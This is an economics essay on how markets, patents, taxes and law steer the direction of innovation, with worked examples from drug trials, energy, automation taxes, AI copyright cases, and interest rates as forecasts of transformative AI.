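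Even the 0.44 depends heavily on the exponent. If energy had the exponent estimated for health care, the same 13 cents of harm would give a ratio of 0.85. The σ and δ used to calculate the energy exponent also come from car makers' patents, while the harm estimate covers all energy use.

The formula values technology by sales, so it also doesn't capture the neglect of people with little money. Crop research, for example, concentrates on the pests of rich countries. Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry, whose work Acemoglu cites, estimate that world agricultural output could be about 58 per cent higher if research were better suited to conditions in poorer countries. If that is even roughly right, this neglect matters more than most of what the formula measures. Acemoglu leaves out research fads, inequality and a lack of variety in research because he sees no good way yet to quantify them.

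### Crowding and racing

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, assume away both of Acemoglu's distortions. In their model, an invention is worth the same to its inventor as to society, and the number of researchers is fixed. Too many researchers still work on the most rewarding problems.

Their simplest example has two researchers and two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. A researcher working alone solves either problem with probability 3/8. If both work on the same problem, they solve it with probability only 1/2, because they partly duplicate each other's work.

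Suppose Ada has already chosen the valuable problem. If Ben joins her, the probability of success rises by 1/8, which adds 0.375 to the expected value of their work. He would also add 0.375 by taking the other problem, so the two choices are equally good for society. But joining Ada gives them equal chances of collecting the prize, which makes Ben's expected reward 0.75, twice what he would expect from the other problem. The difference comes out of Ada's expected reward.

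If there is a second round, society does better when Ada and Ben start on different problems, because an unsolved problem keeps its value and both can work on it in the next round. The expected total is 2.55 if they split up and 2.50 if both start on the valuable problem. Ben still earns more by joining Ada (1.25 against 0.90), because he would receive only part of the benefit of leaving a good problem for later.

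The loss in this example is small. With many researchers and problems, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that the best allocation could be worth up to about 20 per cent more than the market's, depending on how unequal the problems are. They expect larger losses when researchers must also pay to move each time someone else solves their problem. These are rough figures for an abstract economy, not measurements of any real field. The loss disappears if researchers can switch at no cost and never get in each other's way, because everyone then works on the best remaining problem, as the planner would want.

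Stronger patents wouldn't help, because the difficulty arises from nobody owning the unsolved problem, and a patent only gives someone a right to a solution. An owner would limit how many people work on the problem, much as the owner of a lake limits how many boats fish there. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidising the less rewarding lines of research instead, funded partly by levies on patent profits.

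Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus (2017) described a separate problem, in which competing firms race for projects they can finish quickly. Suppose two firms can each develop either a quick fix worth 10, which takes one year, or a thorough solution worth 16, which takes two, and buyers will pay for only one product. A firm without a rival would choose the thorough solution. If both firms work on it, each has an even chance of winning 16, so each expects 8. Either firm can do better by switching to the quick fix and collecting 10 before its rival finishes. Once both switch, each expects only 5, and buyers get the worse product.

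Hopenhayn and Squintani note that Bryan and Lemus assume researchers can switch freely and don't duplicate each other's work, and that crowding may not occur at all under these conditions. Racing and crowding are therefore distinct distortions, and they can push research in opposite directions. A valuable problem attracts too many researchers if it is no harder than the others, but Lee (2020) later finds that it may attract too few if it is also more difficult. Before moving money out of fashionable fields, a funding agency would have to know whether the neglected problems were unprofitable, slow or just hard.

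### Why a tax on harm needs a research subsidy beside it

The standard remedy for an externality is a Pigouvian tax, set equal to the harm an activity does to others so that the price includes that harm. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), by Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous, argues that a carbon tax of this kind is not enough when firms also choose which technologies to develop.

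Markets fail in both production and research. In production, a power company ignores the damage from the coal it burns. In research, an engineer who improves solar panels makes the next improvement easier for others, but she ignores that benefit because nobody pays her for it. A carbon tax corrects the failure in production but leaves most of the failure in research.

Suppose coal power costs 8 cents a unit and does 4 cents of harm, while solar power costs 14 cents. A 4-cent tax raises the price of coal power to 12 cents, which is still below the price of solar. An engineer who could cut the cost of solar to 13 cents would sell nothing, so she works on coal turbines instead. Yet her improvement might have allowed someone else to cut the cost to 10 cents, making solar cheaper than taxed coal.

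The government could make her invention saleable by setting the tax above 5 cents. But until solar caught up, households would pay more for electricity than coal's cost and harm combined. A grant for solar research would get the same engineer to work while the tax stayed at 4 cents. In a summary of the argument, Acemoglu likewise says that relying on the carbon tax alone would slow the change to clean energy and raise its short-run costs. A research grant alone would also fall short, because existing plants would burn as much coal as before.

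How much the subsidy matters depends on how much today's research helps tomorrow's, and on how little of that help the inventor gets paid for. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2023) report evidence of path dependence in firms' choices between green and dirty innovation in *Green innovation and the transition toward a clean economy*, which supports the idea that today's research helps tomorrow's. The inventor's share of the benefit varies. If one large firm expected to make all the later improvements to solar panels itself, it would count their value from the start, and a carbon tax might be enough. A carbon tax wouldn't be enough in an industry where knowledge spreads quickly to rivals.

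### Broad support and a correct price

Many economists would accept most of this and still see little need to steer research in detail. They recommend supporting all research, putting the right price on harm and letting firms choose. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite an estimate that innovations return about twice as much to society as to the firms that make them. If the gap is similar in every field, a tax credit for all research can close it without officials comparing solar panels with batteries. And if firms pay for the harm they do and markups are equal, the terms in the brackets of Acemoglu's formula come to 1, so there is nothing to correct.

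Acemoglu's calculation gives this reply some support. His planner can't tax harm, so the energy estimate shows what redirecting research would achieve without a proper carbon price. Introducing that price would remove part of the gain. He leaves open how far taxes and research policy can replace each other, which he calls a critical question. He also concedes that the overall shortage of research may matter more than its direction.

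But the reply holds only if several conditions are met. A tax credit at the same rate for every field pays for better oil drilling as well as better solar panels, so it leaves the mix roughly unchanged. A single rate is right only if all fields pass on useful knowledge to the same degree, and Acemoglu cites work by Ufuk Akcigit, Douglas Hanley and Nicolas Serrano-Velarde finding that basic research passes on more than applied research. A carbon price doesn't change the margins on cancer drugs. A general subsidy also doesn't relieve crowding if the supply of researchers is fixed, since it raises the reward for popular and unpopular problems alike. The reply is strongest for industries with similar margins and no large unpriced harm, which excludes energy and medicine.

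It is harder to say whether governments could do better with targeted support. Acemoglu's case for it depends on officials being able to measure markups and harms. His estimates for medicine all imply that there should be more prevention, but the best ratio of curative to preventive technology ranges from 55 to 89 per cent below the market's, depending on the regression. An official could reasonably use those figures to justify a moderate subsidy for preventive research, but not to decide what the final mix should be.

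## How property, patent and tax law set the prices innovators face

The drug Yervoy could sell for $120,000 only while the law kept other firms from making it. A different ownership rule would change the profit on such a drug, and research would shift in response. The view that prices are enough to steer technology under settled law treats that law as fixed.

### What an owner sells

The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, illustrated this argument with a bag of peanuts. The law forbids everyone except the owner to eat them, even someone who could take them peacefully. The owner will lift that ban for five cents. How much a buyer will pay depends on the alternatives, which are mostly peanuts other people own. Wages work in a similar way. A worker with no land, food or machinery may not lawfully use anyone else's,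 so he takes a job on an owner's terms. He has some power too, because the owner needs his labour. Hale thought incomes reflected the relative strength of these powers. He called all of them coercive, but said the word was not a condemnation.

The economist Thomas Nixon Carver wanted the state to enforce contracts and property but hardly ever to direct industry. Hale replied that enforcing property already affects "the direction of economic activities", so a government can't avoid influencing it.

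Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that Parliament created England's markets in land and labour through enclosure and the reform of poor relief. The legal scholar Katharina Pistor extends the argument to modern assets in *The Code of Capital* (2019). Land can produce food without a deed, but intellectual property rights, Pistor writes, "exist only in law".

Almost any system of property would give peanuts a price, because they are scarce and people want them. But an idea costs little to copy, so without legal protection competitors would push its price towards zero. The main exception is an idea the inventor could keep secret. The claim that there is no market price before law is therefore much stronger for inventions than for peanuts.

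### Coase's bargain

In an example from Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's crops makes the same decision about adding a steer whether or not the law holds him liable for the damage. A third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops a year. If the rancher is liable, keeping it costs him $3 in compensation. If he isn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 not to keep it, so keeping it means giving up as much as $3. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it adds more than $3 to his income.

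Coase's result is that the outcome maximises the value of production and is "independent of the legal position" if the law clearly assigns the right and bargaining costs nothing. The law still determines who pays whom. It can also affect the outcome if the right is valuable enough to make its holder much richer, because how much people will pay depends on their wealth.

Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining very unrealistic. The parties have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. When this costs more than the bargain would gain, the original legal position stands, even if another would be more efficient.

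Suppose a factory's smoke costs each of a million residents $3 a year, and a filter would cost $1 million a year. The filter is worth buying. If the factory has a right to emit smoke, each resident would gain by contributing a dollar or two, but the smoke continues because collecting a million small payments is expensive and each resident would rather let the others pay. Now suppose the filter costs $5 million a year, which is more than the smoke costs the residents, and any resident can veto the smoke. The factory needs a million signatures, and the last person to sign can demand most of what the factory stands to save, so it buys the filter or closes. In both cases the outcome depends on who started with the right.

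Coase recognised that smoke can affect "a vast number of people", and thought regulation might well work better than bargaining in such cases. He also warned that regulators are fallible, face political pressure and have no competitors, so doing nothing is sometimes best.

The people a new technology will harm often can't bargain with its developers, even if negotiating is cheap. In 1909 nobody could have identified the soldiers whom explosives made from BASF's ammonia would later kill, so those soldiers could not have paid the firm to work on something else. People not yet born have no money to offer and can't sign a contract. Someone could bargain for them, but only if the law appointed a representative and gave that person something to bargain with.

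### Patents and secrets

If law sets the profit on inventions, countries with different patent laws should invent different things. Petra Moser tested this in *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (2005), using the catalogues of two world's fairs, in London in 1851 and Philadelphia in 1876. The catalogues include unpatented inventions, which patent counts miss. Her later review, *Patents and Innovation in Economic History*, gives the samples as 11,610 exhibits from 12 northern European countries in 1851 and 6,482 from 10 countries in 1876. Switzerland and Denmark had no patent protection in 1851, and Switzerland and the Netherlands had none in 1876.

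Countries without patent laws invented at least as much as others, but they invented different things. Switzerland, which had no patent law, sent 110 exhibits per million people to the 1851 fair, against a median of 36. Scientific instruments made up a quarter of the exhibits from countries without patents and a seventh of those from other countries. Instrument makers could rely on secrecy because their products were hard to copy, whereas machinery was easy to take apart and copy. Among British exhibits, 20 per cent of manufacturing machines had patents, compared with 10 per cent of instruments and 8 per cent of food products.

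Two countries at each fair is a small sample, and the Swiss may have been good at instruments for reasons unrelated to patents. The Dutch case is more persuasive because the law changed there. A free-trade party abolished patents in 1869, and food processing, another trade that could keep secrets, rose from 11 per cent of Dutch exhibits in 1851 to 37 per cent in 1876. One of the new products was margarine. A French chemist who believed his patent protected him showed his process to two Dutch businessmen, and they began making margarine in the Netherlands, where the patent didn't apply. The partners later split up, and when one improved the taste, the other couldn't work out how until 1905. Still, this is one country at two fairs on different continents, and the selection of exhibits may also have changed.

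How long a patent lasts can matter as much as whether patents exist. Moser's 2003 draft of the article includes a model in which inventions become obsolete faster in some industries than in others. Suppose a chemical invention earns 10 in its first year and a machine earns 6, and the chemical's earnings then fall by half each year while the machine's fall by a tenth. Under a two-year patent, the chemical earns 15 in total and the machine 11.4, so inventors prefer chemistry. Under a 14-year patent, the term in Britain and the United States in 1851, the chemical earns about 20 and the machine about 46, so they prefer machines.

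Moser found that patent laws affected the direction of innovation but saw no sign that they increased the amount. Donges and Selgert (2021) did find an increase in nineteenth-century Germany, where world's fair exhibits rose after the adoption of Prussian patent law. They attribute this to more competition and a freer spread of knowledge, which is not the usual argument for stronger patents.

Patents also set the price that later inventors pay to use earlier work. In the 1850s Elias Howe owned an American patent broad enough to cover most sewing machines worth selling, and he charged other makers $25 a machine, about a fifth of the average price. In 1856 he and three manufacturers pooled their patents. Members then paid $5 a machine and outsiders paid $15. The pool was the kind of bargain Coase described, and it reduced lawsuits among its members. But Moser and Ryan Lampe found that it pushed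 outside firms towards a substitute technology already known to be inferior. Firms that entered with the substitute were more likely to fail, and improvements in sewing speed slowed until the pool ended in 1877.

Lowering the price of access, by contrast, increased patenting. After the First World War, the American government licensed German-owned chemical patents to American firms without the owners' consent. Moser and Alessandra Voena compared 336 licensed technologies with 7,248 unlicensed ones and found that American patenting rose by 20 per cent in the licensed technologies. Even the German firms that faced the new competition patented more.

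### Cancer drugs and the patent clock

An American patent lasts 20 years, usually counted from a filing date long before the product goes on sale, so longer testing leaves less time to sell the product under patent. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) examines how this affects cancer research. Trials normally have to show that a drug helps patients live longer, so they take longer when patients would survive longer without the drug.

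Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 differed greatly in length. One enrolled men whose cancer had spread and took three years, while the other enrolled men with early, localised cancer and took 18. If a firm files its patent just as the trial starts, the first drug has 17 years of protected sales and the second has two. American law can restore up to five years lost to testing, but that would give the second drug at most seven years, still a much smaller reward. A private company paid for the three-year trial, and the National Cancer Institute, a government agency, paid for the 18-year trial.

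The same pattern appears in their data on cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients with metastatic cancer, of whom about 10 per cent survive five years. Just over 6,000 enrolled patients with localised cancer, of whom about 70 per cent survive that long. More than 17,000 trials were for cancers that had returned, and fewer than 500 were for prevention. Adjusting for the years of life lost to each stage of cancer makes little difference.

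A lack of scientific opportunities in early cancers is unlikely to explain why cancers with longer survival get fewer trials. Budish and colleagues found no such pattern among cancers for which regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, meaning a sign of benefit that shows up sooner than a difference in deaths.

Having fewer trials where patients survive longer doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong, since a planner would also prefer quick results. The paper therefore compares private trials with publicly funded ones. Both became rarer as survival lengthened, but private trials declined more steeply. Public funders may deliberately pick up what companies neglect, which would exaggerate the difference. American regulators had approved six drugs and other technologies for preventing cancer, and all six had relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

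Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long delays in bringing treatments to market, a loss worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year. Patent law causes only part of that loss, since slow trials would delay treatments under any patent system, whoever pays for them. Managers who care too much about the near future would also avoid long trials, and the data can't separate the effect of their impatience from that of the patent term. Starting the patent term when a drug goes on sale would remove the term's bias against long trials but leave the managers' impatience.

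### Taxing workers and machines

Tax law changes the prices of inputs directly. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the effective tax on American labour is 25.5 per cent, mostly payroll and income tax, or 33.5 per cent counting the welfare benefits that people lose when they work. The effective tax on equipment and software was about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the tax reform of 2017.

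An example with invented figures shows how such rates can change a firm's decision. A worker will do a job for $30,000 a year after tax. A machine that can do the same job loses $28,000 of its value each year, and its owners want an annual return of $9,000 after tax. Without taxes, the worker costs the firm $30,000 and the machine $37,000, so the firm hires the worker. If labour is taxed at 25.5 per cent and the machine's return at 10 per cent, the worker costs about $40,300 and the machine $38,000, so the firm buys the machine.

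Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18 per cent on labour and 27 per cent on capital. At those rates, the worker in the example costs $36,700 and the machine $40,300. They estimate that adopting these rates would raise employment across the economy by 4 per cent and reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 per cent. Welfare would rise by the equivalent of only 0.38 per cent of consumption.

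The recommended rates depend on how strongly saving responds to capital taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues assume a moderate response, based on studies of wealthy households in Europe. Many theoretical models assume a far stronger one, and some imply that capital should eventually bear no tax at all. The figure for labour is also debatable, because part of the payroll tax buys the worker a pension. ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank, disputes the comparison of tax rates and argues that taxing machinery more would slow wage growth. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that the argument ignores what supermarket staff can do once self-checkout machines replace them. But in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, displaced workers do move to other tasks. Automation can still cause a loss because a machine only slightly cheaper than a worker saves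 very little, while the drop in demand for labour puts some people out of work.

Much of the fall in taxes on machines came from rules about when firms can deduct the machines' cost. Suppose a firm buys a $100,000 robot and pays tax at 21 per cent. If it can deduct the whole cost at once, it saves $21,000 in tax that year, and the government later takes 21 per cent of what the robot earns. In effect, the government has bought a 21 per cent share of the robot, and the firm earns the same return on its own $79,000 as it would without the tax. If the firm also borrows to buy the robot and deducts the interest, the tax can become a subsidy.

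The 2017 law allowed this full deduction until 2022 and then began to phase it out. A 2025 law restored it permanently. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) gives the effect on corporate investments financed by a typical mix of debt and shareholders' money. Its method differs from Acemoglu and colleagues' method, so the levels of its tax rates are not comparable with theirs.

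| Investment | Effective tax before the 2025 law | After |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| Factory buildings | 23.5% | 1.8% |
| Commercial and health-care buildings | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Training in skills specific to the firm | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% |

Before the law, companies paid much less tax on investments in staff training than on investments in custom software. The two rates are now the same. Defenders of full deduction can fairly argue that firms have always deducted wages immediately, so the corporate tax now treats machines and wages alike. The remaining tax gap between the two comes from taxes on workers' pay.

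The effect on investment is probably small. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the new deductions lowered the cost of using business capital by 2.3 per cent, enough to raise investment by about 1.4 per cent. The effect of tax on the direction of research is even less certain. Cheaper robots mean more sales, which should attract inventors through the market-size effect. But Acemoglu and colleagues calculated how tax affects which machines firms use and did not measure what inventors work on.

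### What a book costs an AI company

The price of an input can also depend on an unsettled legal question. Companies train language models on very large numbers of books, and in 2025 American judges began to rule on whether the companies have to pay the authors. The main issue was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission.

In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, as was scanning printed books the company had bought, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. At an assumed $20 a copy, buying the same books would have cost less than $10 million.

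The two sides negotiated the $3,000 with statutory damages in view, so it was not a market price for training data. American copyright law sets those damages for each infringed work, starting at $750 in ordinary cases and rising to $150,000 for deliberate infringement. The class action also dealt with one of Coase's obstacles by letting a few lawyers bargain for a very large number of authors and publishers. But the settlement covered past conduct and did not set a fee for future training.

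Other judges reasoned differently. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria found for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* because the writers who sued had offered too little evidence of lost sales. But he thought training without permission would often be illegal, since a flood of machine-written books could reduce demand for the originals. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas had rejected a fair use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, where a start-up had used a rival's legal summaries to build a competing search tool. All three were trial-level rulings, which appeal courts can overturn.

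Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer pays about as much for a book as a reader does, which favours models trained on as much text as possible. Under Chhabria's reasoning, the developer might need a licence from every author. That would make it more profitable to develop methods that learn from fewer books, from works out of copyright or from machine-generated text, and it would favour companies that already own a lot of writing or can afford the licences. These predictions come from the general model of how prices direct research, and nobody can test them properly until the price is clearer.

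### When law follows prices

Defenders of markets can reply that prices also shape law, because much of it grew out of custom and litigation, which both respond to prices. Demsetz made this case in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967). He argued that families among the Montagnais of eastern Canada began to claim exclusive hunting grounds after the fur trade made beaver valuable, because the losses from overhunting had become large enough to be worth preventing. Hayek later argued in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* that judges mostly put into words rules that people already followed.

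Some of Coase's English cases fit this account. In 1861 a court refused to protect a windmill from a new schoolhouse that blocked its wind. A much earlier court had apparently decided the other way, and one legal writer suggested that London's food supply had then depended on its mills. Private parties also shape the law. ProMarket's *The Secret Code of Capital and the Origin of Wealth Inequality* summarises Pistor's argument that private attorneys now do most of the adapting of old legal forms to new assets. American plant breeders, whose rivals could copy a new variety by taking a cutting, persuaded Congress to create plant patents in 1930. Moser reports that nearly half of the plant patents granted by 1970 were for roses, and that American breeders registered fewer new roses after the law than before.

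This reply weakens the idea that politicians first write the rules and markets then follow them, but it is less convincing for the rules that had measurable effects on innovation. Dutch free-traders won the abolition of patents through politics, not because of inventors' needs. A war led to the licensing of German patents, and Congress introduced larger deductions for equipment in the 2000s to stimulate the economy. Governments made these decisions at particular times, and other governments decided differently.

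Custom is also least likely to help where Coase's bargain fails. Hunters who share a forest can develop customs because they see each other's catch, meet every year and suffer themselves if the beaver run out. People who aren't born yet, or who don't yet know that a technology will harm them, can't develop customs about it or sue over it.

Steering is deliberate, and much of the law's effect on innovation is not, so it is an exaggeration to say that politics has already chosen the direction of technology. The legislators who fixed a single patent term for every industry were not choosing late-stage cancer drugs over prevention, and Budish and colleagues think that bias may well be inadvertent. But defenders of settled law can't assume that its effect on research is neutral or that anyone has checked what that effect is. A different patent term, or no patents, would also favour some research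 over other research.

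## What prices can say about the distant future

Property law lets people own things that last, which gives owners a reason to look ahead. Defenders of markets count this among the main strengths of prices. Shareholders can gain today from profits that a firm will not earn for decades, whereas a politician gains little from benefits that arrive after the next election. The extent to which today's prices reflect the distant future matters most for technologies whose effects are slow to appear and hard to reverse.

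### A roof that will fail in ten years

In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, the economist James Miller describes a homeowner who knows that his roof will fail in ten years. Even if he plans to sell the house this year, he gains by repairing the roof, because the house will then sell for more. Suppose the failure would cost the owner at the time $30,000. A buyer who can earn 4 per cent a year elsewhere would need about $20,000 today to cover that cost, so she takes that much off her offer. If the repair costs $12,000, the seller comes out about $8,000 ahead.

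The buyer doesn't have to plan on staying either. If she expects to sell in five years, she has to consider what the next buyer will pay, and that buyer has to consider the one after. Company shares work the same way, because their resale price depends on later dividends. In the Mercatus Center podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, an economist, puts the average wait for the payments behind share prices at 10 or 20 years. A drug company can therefore pay for a trial that will end after most of its current shareholders have sold their shares, although it is unclear from the evidence on cancer trials whether managers are too impatient to do so.

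Miller contrasts the homeowner with politicians, who cannot sell their office for more if they leave the public finances in good order. His example is the American entitlement programmes, whose problems grow the longer politicians put off fixing them. Fixing them now would be unpopular, and voters seldom punish delay, because the subject is complicated and a single vote hardly matters.

The homeowner's incentive depends on the buyer finding out about the roof. A surveyor can inspect a roof, but often nobody knows how to inspect a new technology for harm it might do decades later. Even well-informed buyers would leave a lot out of the price.

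### A trillion dollars in a hundred years

The discount rate is the yearly rate at which investors mark down a future sum to get its value today. A loss of $1 trillion in 100 years is worth about $138 billion today at 2 per cent and $20 billion at 4 per cent. Using the higher rate therefore has the same effect on today's decision as learning that six-sevenths of the damage would never happen.

Discounting can be reasonable. If someone invested $20 billion at 4 per cent for a century, it would grow to about $1 trillion, enough to compensate whoever suffered the loss. But this only works if somebody sets the money aside, several generations leave it alone, and the harm is one that money can compensate for.

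The rate also depends on how much people alive now want to save. They discount the future partly because they expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will matter less to them, and partly because they would simply rather have things sooner. Impatience is a good enough reason to spend one's own money early, but a much weaker reason to ignore harm to somebody else.

### What nobody will own

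A price reflects the wishes of future people only if some later owner will be able to charge them. People in 2126 will probably want oak, so land planted with young oaks can sell for more today than bare land, even though almost none of the eventual customers have been born. Those people will also want a stable climate, and perhaps to be free of a technology their ancestors made impossible to remove. But nobody today owns an asset that would let a later owner charge them for either, and they cannot bid for these things now or bargain with a polluter in the way Coase described.

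Even people alive today can't buy some of the assets that matter. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) considers a sudden advance in AI that raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes a quarter less than before. The household wants to insure itself by owning the companies that gain. But founders and early investors hold much of that equity, and some of the companies don't exist yet, so households bid up the AI shares they can buy. If the chance of such an event is 1 per cent in each period, AI shares cost roughly twice as much as other shares relative to their dividends. AI agents wrote most of the paper to Chen's specification, and its figures come from assumed values.

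If Chen's explanation is even partly right, high prices for AI shares reflect some fear of AI as well as hope for it. Those prices would still make it cheaper for AI companies to raise money, so people who buy the shares to protect themselves against AI would be helping to pay for its development.

### Bets that nobody could collect

A trader who bets that a technology will kill everyone in 20 years can't collect if she is right, because nobody will be left to pay her. She might profit earlier by betting that other investors will become frightened, but only if they do so before the disaster. This problem arises only with disasters that leave nobody to pay or be paid, since insurers and traders can still collect after a hurricane or a stock market crash.

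Andrews and Farboodi (2025) show in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that if two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors believe about futures in which the money will still be worth something. Suppose shares in a cautious laboratory will pay $100 in 20 years if humanity survives, and shares in a reckless one will pay $120. A 10 per cent chance of extinction reduces the value of both by a tenth. If the reckless laboratory raises that chance to 30 per cent, the reduction becomes three-tenths for both, and its shares are still worth 1.2 times as much as the cautious one's.

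When the reckless laboratory raises the risk, its shareholders lose something, but so does everybody else. An investor choosing between the two laboratories therefore has no financial reason to prefer the cautious one. Because research follows relative profit, this seriously limits prices as a guide to its direction.

### Interest rates as a forecast

The prospect of extinction could still affect interest rates by changing what people do beforehand. Someone who expects to be dead next year has little reason to save this year. The same is true of someone who expects to be very rich next year, since she will need the money less then. When people save less, borrowers have to offer a higher return. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) therefore argue that expected extinction and expected rapid growth would both raise real (inflation-adjusted)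 interest rates.

Their basic equation is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption. The term ρ combines people's impatience with their yearly chance of dying, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Lenders want a return that makes up for waiting, for the chance that they'll die before spending the money, and for getting it back when they need it less.

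Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a January 2023 post, which set ρ at 1 per cent and θ at 1. Growth of 2 per cent a year then gives a real rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent, their benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31 per cent. Economists usually put θ between 0.5 and 5, and even at 0.5, growth of 30 per cent would give a rate of 16 per cent. A 5 per cent yearly chance of extinction would add about 5 percentage points whatever θ is, because a lender with a 95 per cent chance of being repaid needs $105.26 back for every $100.

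Some evidence links interest rates to growth. Chow and colleagues found that when rates on inflation-linked bonds were higher in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, growth tended to be faster over the next 10 to 20 years, although these periods overlap, so they aren't independent observations. The evidence on death concerns individuals. After a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Chow and colleagues found essentially no studies of how the risk of human extinction affects interest rates.

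At the end of 2022, the American 30-year real interest rate was 1.6 per cent. Chow and colleagues argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could take a share of perhaps $1 trillion in the US government bond market alone. By March 2026 the rate had risen to 2.75 per cent, which Halperin told the Mercatus Center was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He thought this showed that investors did not confidently expect 30 per cent economic growth soon. He also conceded that it would be hard to tell whether they expected 5 per cent growth, which would itself be astounding.

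A low rate is weak evidence if few traders have considered the question. One reader of *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, objected that no analyst gets paid to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1 or 10 per cent. Traders who have a view may also control too little money to move such a large market. But some companies are investing as if they expected a great deal from AI. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were about double that. They judge that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match.

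Theory doesn't settle even whether rates should rise or fall. Uncertainty about growth lowers them, because people save more to protect themselves against bad outcomes. In the simplest version, this lowers the rate by ½θ² times the variance of growth. If θ is 2 and the standard deviation of growth is 10 percentage points, the rate falls by 2 percentage points.

Interest rates also depend on who receives the gains from AI. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, found that expecting transformative AI could push rates up well before any breakthrough, as households compete to build up wealth. Maresca later described a model in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). In that model, the people whose saving determines the safe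 rate may not share in the gains from AI, so they keep saving.

If Chow and colleagues are right, interest rates would still be a poor guide to direction. Rates could rise to 15 per cent because investors expected either great abundance or extinction, so a government could not tell from the rise whether to speed AI up or stop it. Share prices don't reliably distinguish the two either. Extinction would make shares worthless, but Chow and colleagues point out that rapid growth can also lower their price, by raising the rate at which investors discount future profits. Higher rates would also make distant harm look smaller. At 31 per cent, the $1 trillion loss in 100 years is worth less than $2 today.

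### Bond yields around AI releases

Andrews and Farboodi studied how interest rates move when news about AI arrives. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. For each date, they tracked the yields on American government bonds over windows of 15 and 30 trading days on either side. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it and holds it until it matures.

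Yields fell around model releases, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The decline typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because outside testers already had access to some of the models, and lasted for about six weeks after it. An earlier version by Andrews and Farboodi, limited to releases in 2023 and 2024, also found that long-term yields fell.

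To check whether this could be chance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and compared yield movements around those dates with the movements around the releases. They also divided the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website whose members forecast future events. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. The table gives the probability of a movement at least as large as the one observed if release dates had nothing to do with yields, corrected for the number of bonds tested.

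| Releases | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 17 after which forecasters expected general AI sooner | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| 13 after which they expected it later | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The evidence is fairly strong for releases that forecasters took as a sign of faster progress, but much weaker for all releases over the longer window. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so the windows overlap heavily. A stricter test, which allows for the possibility that laboratories time their releases in response to one another, gives less significant results. Dropping any two or three releases does not change the direction of the result, but dropping some combinations makes the result statistically insignificant.

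Chow and colleagues' argument predicts that good news about AI will raise yields, but yields fell. Under a simple version of the same theory, the fall implies that the average release lowered the growth investors expected by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome (extinction or an end to scarcity) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that would add up to about 1.5 or 2.9 points. Both are hard to believe. The second would require investors to have put the chance of an extreme outcome at 2.9 per cent a year or more before ChatGPT came out. A change in the chance of extinction alone also can't explain the results, because extinction would affect ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally, and ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones.

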